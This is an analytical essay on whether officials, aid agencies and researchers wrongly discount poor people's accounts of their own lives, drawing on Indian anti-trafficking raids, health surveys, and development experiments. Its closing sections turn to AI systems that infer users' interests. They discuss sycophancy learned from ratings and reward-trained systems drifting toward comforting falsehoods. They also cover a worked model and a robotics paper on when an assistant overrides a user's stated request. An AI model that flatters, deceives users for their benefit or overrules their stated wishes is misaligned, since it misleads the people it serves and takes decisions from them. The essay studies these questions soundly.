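One sex worker in the study said, "I am happy with the money I get from sex work." She was supporting her children, her mother and her brother's family, and paying for her granddaughter's education. Homes meant to rehabilitate sex workers taught them to sew and to make pickles and papad, a thin crisp wafer. Pai and colleagues report that nobody could make a living from these skills. The market trader had made the same complaint about tailoring.

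In a foreword, Marjan Wijers of the Dutch group writes that officials treat adult women who chose sex work as helpless victims, and treat those who refuse to call themselves victims as offenders who deserve punishment. If Wijers is right, what a woman said could change her label but couldn't get officials to accept that she had made a decision as an adult. Some of the women could leave the homes only if they promised in writing to give up sex work.

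The people who collected these numbers were campaigning against the law. That may have helped them get honest answers, since a woman is unlikely to confide in the police who have just detained her. But they worked where sex workers' collectives were active, and a woman who wanted to leave the trade might have found it hard to say so to a member of a collective that defends it. They also reached some women only through other members, so some of the statements may be second-hand. The counts differ slightly too. The report says police picked up 244 women and the researchers traced 230, but it tabulates 243. According to an article on the study in Economic and Political Weekly, the researchers interviewed only 23 of the 243 in detail and chose them deliberately, not at random.

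The 79 per cent is therefore not an estimate for India as a whole. But the case against the raids doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if half of the 193 women were misreported or felt pressure to say they were willing, police would still have taken away nearly a hundred adults who didn't want to be rescued.

The number who went back is harder to interpret. Women who had promised to quit took a risk in admitting that they hadn't, so they were probably telling the truth about returning, but their reasons are less certain. According to Pai and colleagues, women left detention with large debts and more firmly under the control of brothel owners, who had paid the police to prevent further raids. A woman who returns because she owes money may not have preferred the work in the first place, and the rescue itself may have caused the debt.

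Defenders of raids usually justify them by saying that brothels hold children and that adults are forced to work there. The study offers little support for the first claim, with two 17-year-olds among the 243. It offers more for the second, since 36 women, about one in seven, had been trafficked. If police believed every woman who said she was willing, they would leave some trafficked women behind, because a coerced woman may say so when the brothel owner is listening. That is a good reason to speak to each woman privately in a safe place, but not to hold her for a year or more, when she has long been away from the owner and may still say she was willing.

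India's women's minister made a different argument for a new anti-trafficking bill, which the lower house of parliament passed in July 2018. According to the Express Tribune, the minister said the bill would put survivors' needs first and stop the authorities from jailing victims found in raids as if they were traffickers. Sex workers' organisations replied that the bill still didn't distinguish victims from women who had chosen sex work, and could keep women who had chosen it in shelters against their will.

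Outside observers have criticised the detentions too. The US State Department wants India to prosecute traffickers, but its *2019 Trafficking in Persons Report* also urged the government to stop forcibly detaining adult victims in shelters. On this view, even a woman who was trafficked should be free to leave. SANGRAM (2016) quotes a United Nations special rapporteur who visited India and concluded that sex workers there "are forcibly detained and rehabilitated". In *Of Raids and Returns*, Dasgupta studied raids in Sonagachi, a red-light district in Kolkata, where sex workers call them *atyachar*, the Bengali for oppression. The women saw the raids as an ordinary kind of violence, and coming back afterwards to rebuild their homes stood out more to them.

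Some judges did listen. In a 2016 case, a court recognised that Priya Gopal Saha was an adult who could make her own decisions and that the authorities had been wrong to send her to a shelter. The Allahabad High Court awarded 500,000 rupees in compensation for another illegal detention under the Act. But a woman needs a lawyer and usually a loan to reach court, and by then she has spent time in the shelter.

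### Development work and research

Far fewer studies measure how development agencies treat what people tell them. *Doing epistemic justice in sustainable development*, by Cummings, Dhewa and colleagues, collects complaints from across the field that accounts of poverty leave out poor people's voices, that agencies give local consultants little credibility, and that researchers from poorer countries are underrepresented even in research about those countries. Most of its authors are development practitioners, and they say they have struggled with these problems themselves.

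They describe their article as a conceptual paper, and it can't show how common the problems are. They searched for sources by starting with Fricker's 2007 book and looking for work that cited it. This is a sensible way to collect ideas about epistemic injustice, but it is unlikely to find agencies that listened well to their clients, because nobody would have a reason to write such a paper about them.

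The philosopher Veli Mitova uses the term "explanatory injustice" for explaining a person's beliefs by a stereotype about her group when one should have looked at her reasoning. The term describes the trader's file better than "disbelief" does, because the aid worker who wrote "conditioned to refuse" attributed the refusal to conditioning instead of considering the trader's reasons.

Researchers can also discount what the people they study say. In *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025) argue that researchers who study how people use computers often discount what trans women say, both on the platforms they examine and in their own methods. When researchers translate participants' words into academic terms, participants may learn that they are "worthy of being observed but not worthy of being observers". The paper supports its argument with six stories from two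 trans women, one who runs an online community and one who is a researcher. These stories can show how discounting happens, including details that a survey would miss, but not how often it happens or whether other participants fare better.

Ajmani and colleagues also ask for more than Fricker, who wants hearers to match their trust to the evidence. They want people to be able to state their gender identity "without question". This demand is easier to defend for gender identity than for every claim a participant makes. For example, a researcher who never questioned what participants said about a platform's effects would have trouble when two of them disagreed.

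Faruk and Lashley (2025), in *Addressing epistemic injustice in the mental healthcare of Indigenous people in Bangladesh*, treat poverty and poor access to schools and mental healthcare as signs that people in power disregard Indigenous voices. They may well be right, but the same shortages could arise under a government that listened carefully but had no money. To tell the difference, researchers would have to find out what people asked for, who heard them and what happened next.

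### Is prejudice the cause?

The evidence that outsiders override people is stronger than the evidence that they do so out of prejudice. In the "Nia" experiment, for example, Schroeder and colleagues hid the country's name so that participants' existing opinions of its people wouldn't affect the results. This made the experiment a cleaner test of whether beliefs about mental capacity matter, but it also removed the opinions that a study of identity prejudice would need to measure. And participants' opinions changed a great deal with the wording of a few statistics, whereas prejudice in Fricker's sense resists even good evidence. Opinions about a real, familiar group might be much harder to change.

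In the raids, too, officials could have had other motives. Pai and colleagues report that police demanded money and sex in return for leaving women alone. An officer who does this may fully believe a woman who says she chose her work. He wrongs her terribly, but he doesn't commit testimonial injustice, which requires a sincere misjudgement. Another officer may also believe her but remove her because the law lets him ignore her consent. Prejudice may still have shaped the law and may explain why so few people objected to it.

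The court records contain more direct signs of prejudice. Pai and colleagues describe a case in which stereotypes about the Banjara, a historically nomadic community, may have contributed to a suspicion that parents had trafficked their own child. The court refused to return the child to them. In another case, a court kept a girl in a shelter and denied her mother custody after an official report that the neighbours had nothing satisfactory to say about either of them. Courts have good reason to be cautious with children, but a family's community and the neighbours' low opinion are poor evidence of trafficking, and the weight they carried is hard to explain without some prejudice.

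A better test would compare how outsiders respond to the same words from different people. Aid workers could read about a woman who turned down a training course, with half told that she sells vegetables from a stall and half that she owns a pharmacy. They would estimate the chance that refusing was better for her, then read her reasons, which are identical in both versions, and estimate it again. If the two groups' first estimates differ, the aid workers start with a lower opinion of one woman's judgement. If the first estimates match but change more after the pharmacy owner's reasons, the aid workers are giving the vegetable seller's words less weight.

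That still wouldn't prove prejudice, because the aid workers might have met many traders who misjudged such courses. So the researchers would then show the aid workers good records of how often traders had been right, and see who changed their estimates. Those who had only been misinformed should start to give the trader's reasons more weight. Anyone who still didn't, but who accepted equally good records about pharmacists, would be showing the resistance to evidence that Fricker describes. An agency could run this test on its own staff with old case files, changing only the client's occupation.

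## How reliable are deprived people's accounts of their own lives?

By themselves, experiments on outsiders can't show a credibility deficit, because they don't measure how reliable the speakers are. If deprived people often misdescribe their own lives, an official who gives their word little weight may be giving it the right weight.

Researchers have seldom directly measured how reliable deprived people's accounts are, because they would need a record of the truth that doesn't come from the speaker. Instead they have compared what people say with life expectancy, wages, household spending or a statistical formula. When an account doesn't match one of these measures, the speaker may have come to want less, as theories of adaptive preference suppose. But she may also have the same wants as anyone else and lack a relevant fact, or she may understand her situation exactly and be modest in describing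 it.

### The widows of Singur

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a public health institute in Calcutta surveyed the people of Singur, a rural area nearby. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal 1949) reported the results, and Amartya Sen made one comparison from them famous in his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Indian widows were often very poor, so Sen doubted that they were so much healthier. He took the figures as a warning against judging people's well-being by what they say about it.

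Sen also separated the two answers. 45.6 per cent of widowers and no widows described their health as "indifferent", while 2.9 per cent of widowers and 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill. So the widows seem to have admitted to definite illness about as often as the widowers did, and the difference was almost entirely in the "indifferent" answers.

Part of the gap could be real. Widowed men could remarry much more easily than widowed women, so those who stayed widowers may have been older and frailer. But it is hard to believe that 97.5 per cent of any group of villagers were in good health a year after a famine.

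The figures are weak evidence of adaptive preferences, because they don't record what the widows wanted. A widow who said her health was fine may still have wanted a doctor. She may have lacked information and thought her aches were normal at her age, or she may have known she was unwell but thought a widow shouldn't complain to an official. The second explanation fits the pattern better, since modesty would affect a vague answer like "indifferent" more than a plain statement of illness, but it is still a guess. To find out which was true, researchers would have needed a medical examination and a second conversation between the widow and someone she trusted.

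The person may also not have understood the question as intended. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, repeats a common observation that a rural Indian woman asked about her personal welfare might find the question unintelligible, or answer for her whole family. Sen rejected some writers' conclusion that the idea of personal welfare didn't apply to such women, because being undernourished is bad for a woman whether or not she has ever thought about her own welfare. Sen added that political change and paid work outside the home can quickly alter how women see themselves.

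Widows' answers have not stayed the same. In India's National Sample Survey of 2004, reported illness was 13 per cent more common among older widows than older widowers. The people and questions were different, so this result doesn't correct the Singur figures, but it is evidence against the idea that widowhood makes women permanently unable to notice that they are ill.

### Illness in Kerala and Bihar

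Sen made the same argument about whole populations in *Health* (2002), a commentary in the *British Medical Journal*. Kerala had the highest life expectancy of any Indian state, about 74 years, and nearly all its young people could read. It also had by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where lives were short and schools and clinics were poor, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Someone relying only on these reports would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three.

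Sen argues that deprived people can misjudge their own health because they lack information. People who grow up surrounded by untreated disease may take a curable symptom for a normal part of life. Sen accepts that a person who feels pain is in pain, and that no observer can sensibly tell them otherwise, but they may be wrong about what the pain means or whether anyone could treat it.

In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested the argument that deprivation keeps people from noticing illness, using data on individuals in India. If it did, those with no education should have reported less illness than the most educated, but they reported more on all four measures, including sickness in the past 15 days and poor health in general. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less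 dismissive of what people say about their health.

Both findings can be right. Suppose 40 out of 100 uneducated people are ill but only 20 of them notice and report it, while 15 out of 100 educated people are ill and all of them report it. The reports correctly show that the uneducated group is sicker, but they leave out half of its illnesses. An official could use them to decide where to build a clinic, but not how many beds it needs.

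The wording of the question also matters. A person can say she has been breathless all month without having seen a doctor, but she can't report a diagnosis that nobody has given her. *Socioeconomic inequalities in non-communicable diseases prevalence in India* (Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) points out that unequal access to health care biases figures based on self-reported diagnoses. A poor patient who has never been diagnosed is answering truthfully when she reports no diagnosis, and the researcher makes the error by taking her answer to mean that she is well.

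### Boys who thought school didn't pay

The trader turned down her course partly because she doubted that it led to work. Boys in the Dominican Republic left school for a similar reason, and many of them were probably wrong. Jensen's *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* describes interviews in 2001 with 2,250 boys in eighth grade, the last compulsory year. On average, they expected to earn 3,516 pesos a month in their thirties if they left school then, and 3,845 pesos, or 9 per cent more, if they finished secondary school. About 42 per cent expected no gain. Men in their thirties who had finished secondary school actually earned about 41 per cent more than those who had left after eighth grade.

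At half the schools, chosen at random, the interviewers ended by telling the boys what men with different amounts of schooling earned. Four to six months later, these boys' estimates of how much secondary school would add to monthly earnings had risen by 366 pesos more than the estimates of boys at the other schools. Over the next four years, they completed an average of only 0.20 more years of schooling than the other boys, and the share who finished secondary school did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

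This is the clearest evidence of missing information. The interviewers only read out some numbers, and didn't try to change the boys' attitudes or tell them to aim higher, yet some boys stayed at school longer. Those boys had presumably wanted a better income all along and had been wrong about how to get one.

Jensen mentions that low expectations could be sour grapes, a result of leaving school rather than a cause. A boy whose family can't afford school might protect himself by saying that school is worthless. Yet boys from the poorer half of households raised their estimates by 344 pesos, almost as much as the 386 pesos among the better-off half. If they had been protecting themselves from disappointment, one would expect them to resist the news more than the better-off boys did. But their schooling rose by only 0.04 years, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.33 years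 for the better-off boys.

The most likely reason is that the poorer boys believed the figures but still couldn't afford to stay in school. J-PAL's *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education*, a summary of the experiment, recommends helping such families with the costs of schooling. An official who saw only the enrolment lists might have concluded that poor boys don't value education even after someone explains its benefits to them. Jensen didn't design the experiment to compare richer and poorer boys, though, and advises some caution about the difference between them.

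Some of the boys may also have been right. The 41 per cent was a national average, and a boy who went to a bad school or expected employers to discriminate against him might have had good reason to expect less. Jensen answers that the boys were just as pessimistic about what other men earned, so their doubts weren't only about themselves. In a follow-up to this research, Berry and Coffman (2012) found that people in their sample judged the wages of workers with different amounts of schooling quite accurately, but greatly underestimated the chance of having a job, especially for the highly educated.

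More than 70 per cent of the boys had learned about earnings mainly from people they knew in their own community, and the trader likewise relied on what she saw of her two neighbours. If nine in ten graduates of the tailoring course found work, the chance that both neighbours would fail to is only 1 per cent, so her evidence counts heavily against a claim like that. But the chance is 25 per cent if half of them found work and 49 per cent if only three in ten did, so two neighbours are weak evidence about which of those is true. The agency's records could settle it, if it has kept any. Jensen had no usable figures on Dominican earnings when he began, and had to survey 1,500 households to collect them. A teacher who told the boys before then that school pays would have been right, but would also have been guessing.

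### Cash, alcohol and tobacco

Researchers can also check outsiders' predictions, such as the common one that recipients of cash aid will spend it on alcohol or tobacco. *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods*, a 2017 review by the economists David Evans and Anna Popova, covered 19 studies that measured how cash transfers changed spending on alcohol, tobacco and similar goods. On average, this spending fell by 0.18 standard deviations, a small drop compared with the ordinary differences between households. Almost every study found no significant change or a decrease, and the pattern held in Latin America, Africa and Asia.

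Evans and Popova suggest several reasons why recipients didn't buy more beer, even though one would normally expect people with more money to buy a little more of most things. Money can make school fees or a small business newly affordable, so a household gives up more by spending it on drink. Many programmes pay women, who may then have more say in what the household buys. And officials often tell recipients that the money is for their children.

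That last reason could also bias the spending figures, most of which come from what households told interviewers. If recipients and other households underreport their drinking equally, the comparison between them still works. But recipients who have heard that the money is for the children, and who think the interviewer might stop it, have more reason to underreport. Their reported drinking could therefore have fallen slightly even if they drank slightly more.

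Concealment is unlikely to explain the whole result. It would have to be large, and larger among recipients, in many programmes with different rules and interviewers. A later review, *Myth-Busting?* (Sudhanshu Handa and colleagues, 2018), covered eight evaluations of large government programmes in sub-Saharan Africa that paid cash without conditions. It also found no sign that the money increased spending on alcohol or tobacco.

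These reviews show that a popular reason for discounting what poor people say they want is mostly wrong. An aid worker who hears "I would spend it on food and school fees" but suspects the money might go on drink is relying on a generalisation that failed in almost every place where researchers tested it. The reviews don't show that poor people describe their own wants accurately, since nobody compared each person's stated plans with what that person later bought.

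### Who is poor?

To identify poor households for aid, governments often use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts how much a household consumes from things an official can see, such as the roof, the floor and whether there is a motorcycle outside. The alternative is to ask the neighbours. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas et al., 2012) compared the two methods in an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages. The government applied the formula in some villages, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest in others, and a third group of villages combined the methods. The selected households received a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3.

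Alatas and colleagues had already surveyed what households consumed, and they counted a household as poor if it consumed less than $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. By that standard, the formula misclassified about 30 per cent of households, and the villagers' rankings about 33 per cent. They calculated that this difference was too small to have much effect on poverty in a typical programme. For the very poorest households, the villagers did at least as well as the formula.

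There was no evidence that local leaders steered the money to their friends and relatives, but with only $3 at stake they had little reason to, and a bigger programme might tempt them more. Tiredness played some part in the errors. Villagers ranked the households in a random order, and they were more accurate about those they ranked earliest.

The main explanation was that the villagers had a different idea of poverty. They considered a household's ability to earn, and ranked widows' households as poorer than their consumption alone would suggest. A formula that predicts consumption will rate a widow as comfortable if she is eating adequately this month because her brother sent money, but her neighbours know that he may not send any next month. The villagers' rankings also matched people's own assessments of how well off they were more closely than the formula did, and villages that did their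 own ranking were more satisfied with the result and complained less.

Whether the villagers made more mistakes than the formula depends on what the programme is for. If the government wants to reach people who consume less than $2 a day, the formula was slightly more accurate, and the government could reasonably prefer it. If it wants to reach people who can't support themselves, part of the villagers' 33 per cent error rate wasn't error. The villagers were judging each other as well as themselves, so this case differs from a trader explaining her own choice. But an official might have thought these poor people incapable of the task, and their error rate was within three percentage points of the formula's even when measured by consumption.

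### Lives against income

Some questions can't be answered with measured wages or consumption. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, compares programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes, so it has to decide how much income is worth the same as preventing one death. For years it used its own staff's judgements. In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight asked nearly 2,000 people in poor communities in Kenya and Ghana, who were much more like the people these programmes serve than GiveWell's staff were.

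IDinsight asked in two ways. In the first, people imagined a disease with a known risk of death and said what they would pay for a vaccine or medicine that reduced the risk. Small probabilities confuse almost everyone, so the interviewers explained them with pictures and checked that people understood. Dividing the payment by the reduction in risk gives an implied value for one life. For example, if 1,000 people each paid $100 to cut their risk of death by 5 in 1,000, they would spend $100,000 and expect to prevent five deaths, which implies a value of $20,000 per life.

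In the second, people chose between two programmes for a community. One saved more lives, and the other saved fewer but gave more families a large cash transfer. The interviewers changed the numbers to look for the point at which a person switched from lives to cash.

About 38 per cent of people always chose the programme that saved more lives, however many transfers the other one offered. Overall, people valued preventing deaths more highly, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell's staff typically had. They also valued the lives of children under five more than those of older people. Their reasons included the worth of any human life and what a child who survived might go on to do.

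Nothing in these answers suggests that people had become so used to losing children that they accepted it, though an outsider looking for adaptive preferences would have expected that. The answers are still hard to turn into a number. What someone would pay for a vaccine depends on how much money she has, so a low figure may show only that she is poor. Asking people to choose between programmes avoids that problem but creates another. If one person refuses every trade, her answer implies an infinite value, which makes the average infinite too. She may hold a considered principle that nobody should exchange another person's life for money, she may not have taken an imaginary programme seriously, or she may have said what she thought a decent person should say to an interviewer.

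GiveWell based the weights it adopted in 2020 60 per cent on a survey of its donors, 30 per cent on IDinsight's survey of people in Kenya and Ghana, and 10 per cent on the views of its staff. For example, if donors and staff both valued preventing a death at 100 units of extra income, and the people IDinsight surveyed valued it at 200, the combined value would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200, or 130.

It isn't obvious that giving people 30 per cent of the weight, up from zero before 2019, amounts to a credibility deficit. Fricker's standard is how likely a speaker is to be telling the truth, and there may be no truth about how many transfers equal a life. Donors can also say that it is their money. But the people surveyed in Kenya and Ghana know what it is like to live on very little where children often die, and few donors do. Doubts about hypothetical questions can't justify the difference in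 weight on their own, since the donors were answering hypothetical questions too. A better reason would be that the interviewers' two methods gave answers that are hard to reconcile, or that people in two countries can't speak for everyone GiveWell's charities serve. Both are doubts about the evidence, which a larger survey could reduce.

### Answers fitted to the listener

Nearly all this evidence comes from questionnaires given by strangers, which is a problem because people decide what to say partly based on who is asking. Nussbaum remarks in *Women and Human Development* that what women say in the presence of oppression often differs greatly from what they tell people they trust, or from what they do in secret.

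In a 2011 article, *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, Kristie Dotson analyses testimonial smothering, a form of silencing in which a speaker cuts her testimony down to what she thinks her audience can take in. Dotson describes three conditions that usually hold when this happens: what the speaker would have said is risky for her, the listener has shown her that he or she won't understand it properly, and that failure comes, or seems to come, from a harmful kind of ignorance.

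One of Dotson's examples comes from the writer Cassandra Byers Harvin. A white woman in a library asked Harvin, who is Black, what she was working on. Harvin said she was researching how to raise Black sons in American society, and the woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons. The question and its tone discouraged Harvin, so she pretended to be short of time and ended the conversation. The woman could have left believing that Harvin had little to say on the subject.

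Dotson also discusses Black women in the United States who kept quiet about domestic violence. They had reason to fear that a white audience would take what they said as proof that Black men are violent. A researcher who counted only their complaints would have underestimated the violence, much as Sen thought the Singur survey underestimated the widows' ill health. But these women knew that they were being hurt and that it was wrong.

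Smothering makes people say less than they know. When the listener has something to give, people may instead ask for whatever is on offer. The anthropologist David Mosse saw this while working as a consultant on a British-funded farming project among Bhil villagers in western India in the 1990s. The project was supposed to follow the villagers' priorities, so its staff held public meetings at which people drew maps, ranked their problems and listed their needs. In a 2001 essay, *"People's Knowledge", Participation and Patronage*, Mosse argued that these lists largely reflected what the villagers thought the project could supply, because they had learned which requests were likely to succeed. The staff, who had targets to meet, were glad to record requests that they could deliver quickly, and so they recorded the project's own plans as local knowledge.

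The meetings were also public and rather formal, and influential men could present their own interests as the village's. Women often stayed away or said little. The "community's needs" in the plan therefore partly reflected who felt able to speak in front of project staff.

The villagers knew what they wanted, and they weren't necessarily lying. A farmer who most wants a well may also be glad of free seedlings, and if the project only has seedlings, it makes sense to ask for those. The request is therefore poor evidence of the farmer's first choice. Suppose that 40 farmers in 100 want trees most, and that 90 per cent of both these farmers and the rest ask a visiting forestry project for trees. Of the 90 who ask, 36 want trees most, which is still 40 per cent, so the project has learned nothing about the farmers' priorities. Now suppose that a visitor with nothing to hand out asks the same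 farmers what they most want. Perhaps 90 per cent of those who want trees most name trees, and so do 20 per cent of the others. Then 48 farmers name trees, and 36 of them, or 75 per cent, want trees most.

The farmers know their own minds equally well in both cases, but their answers are much more informative in the second because of who is asking. If an agency finds its clients' statements vague, changeable or suspiciously convenient, it has therefore learned something about how its clients see the agency. It can find out more by sending someone who has no say over the aid, asking in private, or asking what people would want if the project had never come.

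Some women in Maharashtra signed promises to give up sex work so that they could leave shelters. This is an extreme case, because the promises were evidence of little except the shelters' rules. The trader faces less pressure, but if she comes back a year later and says she would like to take the tailoring course after all, there are several possible reasons. She may have changed her mind, the classes may have moved to the evening, or she may have heard that the agency lends money only to people who have finished a course.

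## How does an AI system that infers people's interests come to disbelieve what they say?

Suppose the agency replaces the aid worker with an AI assistant on the market trader's phone. The assistant can send her either help with her stall or adverts for waged jobs. She types that she wants help with the stall, but in the past month she has opened many job adverts. Whoever builds the assistant has to decide beforehand how much weight to give her words relative to her clicks.

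The builders could make the system simply do what a person says, but many researchers have reasons not to, some of which come directly from the literature on adaptive preferences.

### Why look past what people say?

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) compares six possible aims for an AI system: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. Instructions are a poor target because people rarely say everything they mean. King Midas, for example, did not mean to include his food when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Behaviour is a poor target partly because, as Sen argues, people with little hope come to want less. A system that learned from Jayamma's forty-five years at the brick kiln might conclude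 that she liked carrying bricks and find her more of the same work. Gabriel warns that such data can reflect "entrenched discrimination".

An AI system that aims at people's informed preferences has to apply what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens", and somebody has to decide what counts as a distortion. Most people agree that food, shelter and health are good for them, which makes interests seem a safer target, but Gabriel also counts autonomy among a person's interests. A system that overrules a woman for the sake of her health therefore damages one of her interests to serve another. Gabriel instead favours moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

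In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that AI should serve what people aspire to rather than the preferences they show. Their best evidence is that AI systems learn to flatter users. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but when they rate answers one at a time they reward agreement, so systems trained on those ratings learn to agree with users who are wrong. Here Kazeev and Phan believe what people say over how they behave, so an AI system can look past the preferences people show without disbelieving what they say.

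Kazeev and Phan also discuss preferences that fit bad institutions. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said it was common to get a job through personal connections. Kazeev and Phan call such preferences "rational adaptations to extractive institutions, not character defects", and argue that an AI system that helped everyone use connections would strengthen those institutions. They want every system to be competent within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, whatever local opinion prefers, and to adapt to local values only beyond that minimum. Jayamma's granddaughter would have had to pay for a chance at a nursing job. An assistant held to this minimum could believe everything she said about the hospital and still refuse to help her pay. That might be better for the country, but she would still be at home, with a diploma and no nursing job.

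Kazeev and Phan warn that, under their own proposal, a system rewarded for good outcomes will learn that comforting falsehoods often produce them, because patients who are overconfident about a treatment stick to it better. They therefore rule out lying to users for the users' own good, even when it works. This prevents paternalism through deception, but a system can still honestly tell the trader that it is ignoring her request because it knows better.

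In another paper titled *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the more modest demand that companies offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply each time, but over several weeks it can keep her from facing the obvious. Ordinary training doesn't penalise this, because raters judge one reply at a time.

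In Anderson and colleagues' design, the user chooses whether the assistant should do as she asks, think with her or challenge her. When it disagrees, it explains why, and she can overrule it. The trader never asked the aid worker to challenge her and couldn't overrule the file. Much of the worry about paternalism in her case therefore doesn't apply to this design, although Anderson and colleagues admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. They also want the system to watch for "escalating certainty around weak evidence". That might catch a user who is sliding into a delusion, but also one who is right and tired of being contradicted. Their remedy is mild at first. The assistant would mention the pattern and ask whether she wants a different mode, which gives her a chance to answer.

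A system also helps to form the preferences it measures. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to values, and point out that it is unclear which layer should have authority. They cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences at face value under inequality. One of their tests is whether the person endorses how things went, judging by the preferences she ends up with. This resembles Khader's question about whether someone might change her mind in better conditions. But a system that has changed what the trader wants may also have secured her approval, so Kanwal and Tran want separate limits on manipulation.

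### Her word against her clicks

All these proposals leave open the engineering question of how far a sentence from the user should change the system's estimate of what she wants. Researchers in reward learning, the field that builds systems to infer people's wants from what they do and say, had a standard answer by 2020. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that one formula could cover demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, switching a robot off, and ordinary language. It treats each as a choice from a set of options and assumes people usually but not always choose what serves their goals. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × reward), where the reward is how good the result would be for the person. The rationality parameter, β, sets how closely her choices follow her goals. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high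 values she almost never makes a mistake.

Call help with the stall goal A and a job with wages goal B. From the trader's clicks, the assistant gives B a probability of 0.8 and A a probability of 0.2. She then says "I want A". To keep the sums simple, suppose she could only have said "I want A" or "I want B", and that getting what she wants is worth 1 to her and getting the other thing is worth 0. The formula then makes her e^β times as likely to say "I want A" if she wants A as if she wants B, so her statement multiplies the odds for A by e^β:

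odds for A after she speaks = (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × e^β

| β for her statement | How often the model expects her to name her real goal | Probability of A after she says "I want A" | What the assistant sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.65 | Help with the stall |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.29 | Job adverts |
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 | Job adverts |

The assistant complies with the user's statement if β is 2 but overrides the same statement if β is 0.5. The switch comes at 1.39, where the model expects her to name her real goal 80 per cent of the time, which makes her statement as strong as the evidence from her clicks. β therefore sets how much credibility the assistant gives her, and somebody usually chooses it before she has typed anything. If people like her name their goals correctly 88 per cent of the time, but the designers set β at 0.5, the model expects her to do so only 62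 per cent of the time, a credibility deficit of 26 percentage points.

A β of zero corresponds to the aid worker's assumption that the trader would defend her choice anyway. Assuming that her word was informative, with a ratio of three to one, corresponds to a β of about 1.1. Given these clicks, that β would raise the probability only from 0.2 to 0.43.

In the formula of Jeon and colleagues, each kind of evidence, including clicks, can have its own β, and a designer who trusts behaviour more than talk will set them differently. If the assistant started with no opinion and the clicks alone produced the four-to-one odds for B, halving their β would cut the odds to two to one. The trader's statement would then outweigh the clicks if its own β were above 0.69. The designer would have good reason to halve the clicks' β if the app lists job adverts at the top of the screen, or if the trader's daughter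 borrows the phone. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody sees the options a person was choosing from, the system may get them wrong and misjudge what she wants.

The trader could also repeat herself. The formula multiplies independent pieces of evidence, so at a β of 0.5 the assistant would defer to her the third time she said it, when the probability of A reached 0.53. But a designer could reasonably object that saying something three times isn't three separate observations. If the assistant counts repetitions as one statement, repeating it has no effect.

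### What behaviour can't reveal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a system can't learn β from behaviour alone, however long it watches people. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. The system sees only the actions, and for any actions and any reward function, there is a planner that would turn that reward function into those actions.

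Three absurd explanations fit everybody perfectly:

- She wants exactly what she does, at every moment, and is fully rational.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option.
- She wants nothing, and just behaves that way.

Scientists normally handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the absurd ones add only a line or two of code to that, so they are among the simplest. A sensible account of her wants and biases needs more information, such as how much an irrelevant number sways her when she buys chocolate and when she buys wine. The program for any sensible account is also about as long as the one for its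 exact reverse, in which she wants the opposite and pursues it perversely. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue well that sensible accounts are more complicated, but that claim is a conjecture.

For example, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better, and be letting him win to flatter him. Her call alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Philosophers faced the same problem with Jayamma at the brick kiln, whose silence about her wages fitted both Nussbaum's account of her and Baber's.

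People judge each other's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about what it is reasonable to do. The assumptions also vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of somebody's irrationality therefore depends partly on the assumptions of whoever wrote it. If the designers of the trader's assistant have never lived from one morning's takings to the next, their idea of a reasonable choice will go into β.

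The proof also applies to speech, since talking is something people do. We can't derive from observation either that people mostly mean what they say or that their clicks show what they really want, so a designer who trusts clicks over words isn't being more scientific.

### When disobeying helps

There is a respectable argument for sometimes overriding people. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a simplified world in which a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot does whatever she says. Another estimates what she cares about from all her orders so far, then does what seems best by that estimate. If its model of her is correct, the second robot does at least as well as the first on average, and better unless she is perfectly rational. This is because after, say, fifty orders it has a good idea of what matters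 to her and can recognise when the next order is a mistake.

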